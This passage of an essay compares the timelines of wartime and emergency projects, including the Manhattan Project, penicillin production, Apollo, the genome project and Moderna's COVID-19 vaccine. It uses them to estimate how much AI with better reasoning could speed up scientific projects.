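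At Hanford in Washington state, the chemical company DuPont broke ground for the first large reactor's cooling plant on 27 August 1943, and the reactor started 13 months later. It shut down within two days because xenon-135, which forms when uranium splits, was absorbing too many neutrons. DuPont had fitted spare tubes, and loading them with uranium overcame the problem. Los Alamos received its first plutonium on 2 February 1945, 128 days after the reactor started, which is longer than the whole project takes in the thought experiment.

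That wait was partly due to nuclear physics. Uranium in a reactor becomes neptunium before it becomes plutonium. Half the remaining neptunium decays every 2.4 days, so 99% of it decays in about 16 days. The irradiated uranium also had to sit for several weeks until it was less radioactive. Better foresight might have avoided the xenon problem, though. According to the National Park Service, the reactor did not reach full power until February.

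The Hiroshima bomb used uranium. Construction of the electromagnetic plant at Oak Ridge began in February 1943, and a year later the plant had made about 200 grams of uranium that was only 12% uranium-235. The original plan was to produce 100 grams of uranium-235 a day from 2,000 tanks. At that rate, producing the roughly 50 kilograms in the bomb would take 500 days. Ten times as many tanks could have produced it in 50 days, but the project would have had to build them first.

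If everything before the Hanford groundbreaking had been instant and the rest had gone as it did, the Manhattan Project would have tested its plutonium bomb after 23 months instead of 35, only about one and a half times as fast. But construction could have gone faster too. In the summer of 1943, DuPont stopped work on the plutonium extraction plants because it was short of workers and final blueprints.

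### Penicillin and the citric acid industry

Alexander Fleming noticed in 1928 that a mould killed bacteria, but few people tried to turn its product, penicillin, into a drug until Howard Florey and Ernst Chain's team at Oxford started work on it about ten years later. In the summer of 1941, Florey and his colleague Norman Heatley took the mould to the United States to ask for help producing penicillin.

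At a government laboratory in Peoria, Illinois, Andrew Moyer suggested growing the penicillin mould in corn steep liquor, a waste product of starch-making, which greatly increased the yield. *The Discovery of Penicillin* reports that a strain from a mouldy cantaloupe in a market produced six times as much penicillin as Fleming's. In March 1944 Pfizer began making penicillin in 14 tanks of 9,000 gallons each at a former ice factory in Brooklyn, according to National Geographic's *How World War II put penicillin into every pharmacy*. Allied soldiers carried the drug ashore at Normandy that June. American output grew more than 300-fold between 1943 and 1945. The price fell from $20 a dose in July 1943 to 55 cents three years later, according to the USDA Agricultural Research Service's *Penicillin*.

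The companies could build on existing industrial methods. *Antibiotic Resistance and the Biology of History* notes that American firms were already growing moulds in large vats, and that Pfizer had used a mould to make citric acid since 1919. Wartime rules also helped. *Alexander Fleming* describes an unprecedented exchange of technical information among more than 20 companies, and *Technology transfer, intellectual property, and the fight for the soul of WHO* reports that the government made firms license their penicillin patents to it.

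Chemists also tried to make penicillin without the mould, but that effort failed, and the first complete synthesis came only in 1957. Growing the mould still took days per batch, so most of the gain came from bigger tanks and better yields. The longest delay was the decade before anyone made a serious effort. A better reasoner who read Fleming's 1929 paper might have seen its importance much sooner.

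### Apollo and the Human Genome Project

When President Kennedy proposed a Moon landing on 25 May 1961, the only American to have flown in space had made a 15-minute trip. But NASA had already been developing the huge F-1 engine for more than two years. Oscillations in the flame sometimes destroyed the engine, and nobody could calculate how to prevent them. Engineers set off small bombs inside running engines to see whether the flame would settle down. They needed about 2,000 full-scale tests over several years to find a reliable design.

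NASA saved time by flying all three stages of the Saturn V rocket together on its first launch, in November 1967, instead of adding them one at a time. It put astronauts on the rocket's third flight. Other parts of the programme suffered from haste. In January 1967 a fire during a ground test killed three astronauts, and no Apollo crew flew until more than 20 months later.

The Human Genome Project had no such emergency behind it, and it sped up mostly because of better methods. Yudkowsky and Soares note in *Won’t AIs be limited by their ability to design and run experiments?* that the project came in $300 million under its $3 billion budget and that researchers mapped most of the genome in the last two years. The dates are slightly off, because the project announced a draft covering about 90% of the genome in June 2000, almost three years before it finished. Coverage had also risen faster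 than they suggest, from about 10% to 90% in roughly 15 months, after laboratories installed faster machines and a private company, Celera, began to compete with them.

Laboratories could read many pieces of DNA at once, so this stage needed few rounds of work that had to happen one after another. Before that, researchers had spent about eight years making maps and improving their methods. An AI system might have shortened that period considerably, but it would still have had to build and test the machines.

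### Eleven months to a COVID-19 vaccine

Chinese scientists published the genetic sequence of the new coronavirus on 11 January 2020. Gigafact, a fact-checking site, reports that Moderna settled the design of its vaccine two days later. American regulators authorized it on 18 December, 342 days after the sequence appeared:

| Step | Finished | Days | What took the time |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
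| Designing the vaccine | 13 January | 2 | Applying years of earlier research |
| Making the first batch for people | 7 February | 25 | Manufacturing |
| Checking and shipping it | 24 February | 17 | Quality tests, which normally include growing any microbes for 14 days |
| Preparing the first trial | 16 March | 21 | Permission and organization |
| Early trials | 27 July | 133 | Choosing a dose, watching immune responses, preparing the main trial |
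| Main trial | 30 November | 126 | Recruitment, two doses, infections and follow-up |
| Review | 18 December | 18 | Regulators' analysis and meetings |

Instant design would have saved two days, or 0.6% of the total.

The main trial enrolled about 30,000 people, who received two doses 28 days apart. Regulators wanted half of them to have at least two months of follow-up after the second dose, so the trial would have needed about 88 days even if everyone had enrolled on the first day. Wikipedia gives the final count as 11 cases of COVID-19 in the vaccinated group and 185 in the placebo group. Because the effect was so large and the virus was spreading so fast, the trial recorded enough infections quickly, in about the time the safety follow-up took.

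If Moderna had skipped the early trials, enrolled everyone in the main trial on one day and received a decision within a week of the results, the process would have taken 139 days: 44 for design, production and checks, 88 for the trial and seven for the review. That would have been about two and a half times as fast as the real schedule. It would have been reckless, because nobody yet knew which dose was safe. The first batch was also far too small for 30,000 people.

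Some of the remaining delay was administrative. MacAskill and Moorhouse note in a footnote that the regulator's main meeting on Pfizer's vaccine came almost a month after the company announced its trial results. They suggest this may be because the regulator has to announce such meetings at least 15 days ahead.

### The years before January 2020

Moderna could design its vaccine in two days because researchers had already answered the hard questions. In 2005 Katalin Karikó and Drew Weissman reported how to modify RNA to reduce the harmful immune reaction it provokes. Work on the 2002 SARS virus had suggested that a vaccine should target the spike protein, according to *Efficacy and Safety of the mRNA-1273 SARS-CoV-2 Vaccine*. In 2017 a team that included Barney Graham and Jason McLellan described how to hold the spike of a related virus in the shape the immune system needs to recognise.

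Moderna had also enrolled more than 2,000 healthy volunteers in nine trials of other mRNA vaccines since December 2015. Its COVID-19 vaccine took five years if counted from the first of those trials, and 15 if counted from Karikó and Weissman's discovery.

Boston Magazine's *The Untold Story of Moderna’s Race for a COVID-19 Vaccine* reports that just before the pandemic, Moderna hoped to have an mRNA vaccine on the market within a few years. If that meant the end of 2022, the emergency cut the time between first trial and first product from seven years to five, a speed-up of only 1.4 times.

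### Where the extra speed came from

Companies normally finish one step before starting the next, but money allowed these projects to do several steps at once. Moderna told the House Energy and Commerce Committee (2021) that it had delivered 17.8 million doses by the end of 2020, less than two weeks after authorization. It could do this only because it had started large-scale production before it knew whether the vaccine worked, at the risk that the doses would be worthless if the trial failed.

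The American government reduced the chance that one failure would stop the whole effort by backing COVID-19 vaccines based on three different technologies. By the end of 2020, regulators had authorized two vaccines, both made with mRNA. Merck, one of the world's largest vaccine makers, gave up on both of its candidates in January 2021.

Relaxed rules and accepted risk probably saved months in most of these projects. Emergency authorization let people receive the vaccines long before full approval. Groves could commit hundreds of millions of dollars to unproven methods without a public debate because the Manhattan Project was secret. Better ideas mattered most for penicillin and the genome. They also explain how Moderna designed its vaccine in two days, although most of those ideas came before the work began.

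AI that reasoned better than people would supply the ideas directly. It might also reduce the need to try several approaches at once, since a team would not have to build several plants if it could predict which method of making uranium-235 would work. But someone would still have to pay for the plant and be willing to act on the prediction.

### Crash programmes that did not deliver

People remember these five projects because they succeeded, and NASA's decision to test the whole Saturn V at once looks wise partly because it worked. The Soviet Union also hurried to reach the Moon, and it never test-fired the whole first stage of its N1 rocket on the ground. All four N1 launches failed between 1969 and 1972.

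President Nixon signed the National Cancer Act in December 1971, and the budget of the National Cancer Institute more than tripled over the next six years. Some campaigners had hoped for a cure by 1976. But the American death rate from cancer rose until 1991, and has since fallen by about a third, partly because fewer people smoke. In 1971 biologists had not yet identified any of the human genes whose mutations drive cancer, so even with more money, researchers could not yet develop drugs to target them. Similarly, about 40 years of research has not produced a licensed HIV vaccine.

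Fusion power is harder to interpret. The physicist Homi Bhabha predicted in 1955 that people would learn to control fusion within two decades, and no power station uses it yet. But fusion researchers can fairly say they were underfunded. A 1976 American plan set out spending levels that might have produced a demonstration reactor by 1990 at the earliest, and actual budgets soon fell far below them. ITER, an international fusion experiment in France, has received many billions of euros since its partners signed an agreement in 2006. But its managers once expected to start it in 2016 and now plan to begin research in 2034.

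Governments also tend to start crash programmes when experts think the basic science is ready. The successful ones therefore show how fast people can finish a project whose main principles are known, but they are much weaker evidence of how fast people could discover missing principles, as cancer researchers had to do.

### Physical limits or human ones

These records may be close to the fastest that nature allows. All five projects had exceptional support, yet most went no more than about four times as fast as their comparisons. Neptunium decays at a fixed rate, mould takes days to grow, and a trial that follows volunteers for two months must last at least that long.

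These mobilizations may have been close only to the limit of what human organizations can manage. DuPont ran short of workers and blueprints, Moderna needed almost three months to enroll its volunteers, and regulators waited for a scheduled meeting. AI and capable robots could plausibly remove much of this delay, and better predictions could prevent faults such as the shorted magnets at Oak Ridge.

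The second reading fits the detailed timelines better, but even on that reading, the same methods could not have been ten times as fast. A tenfold speed-up would have cut the time from sequence to authorization for Moderna's vaccine to 34 days. The company took 42 days just to ship its first batch for testing, according to Clinical Trials Arena, which described that as record speed.
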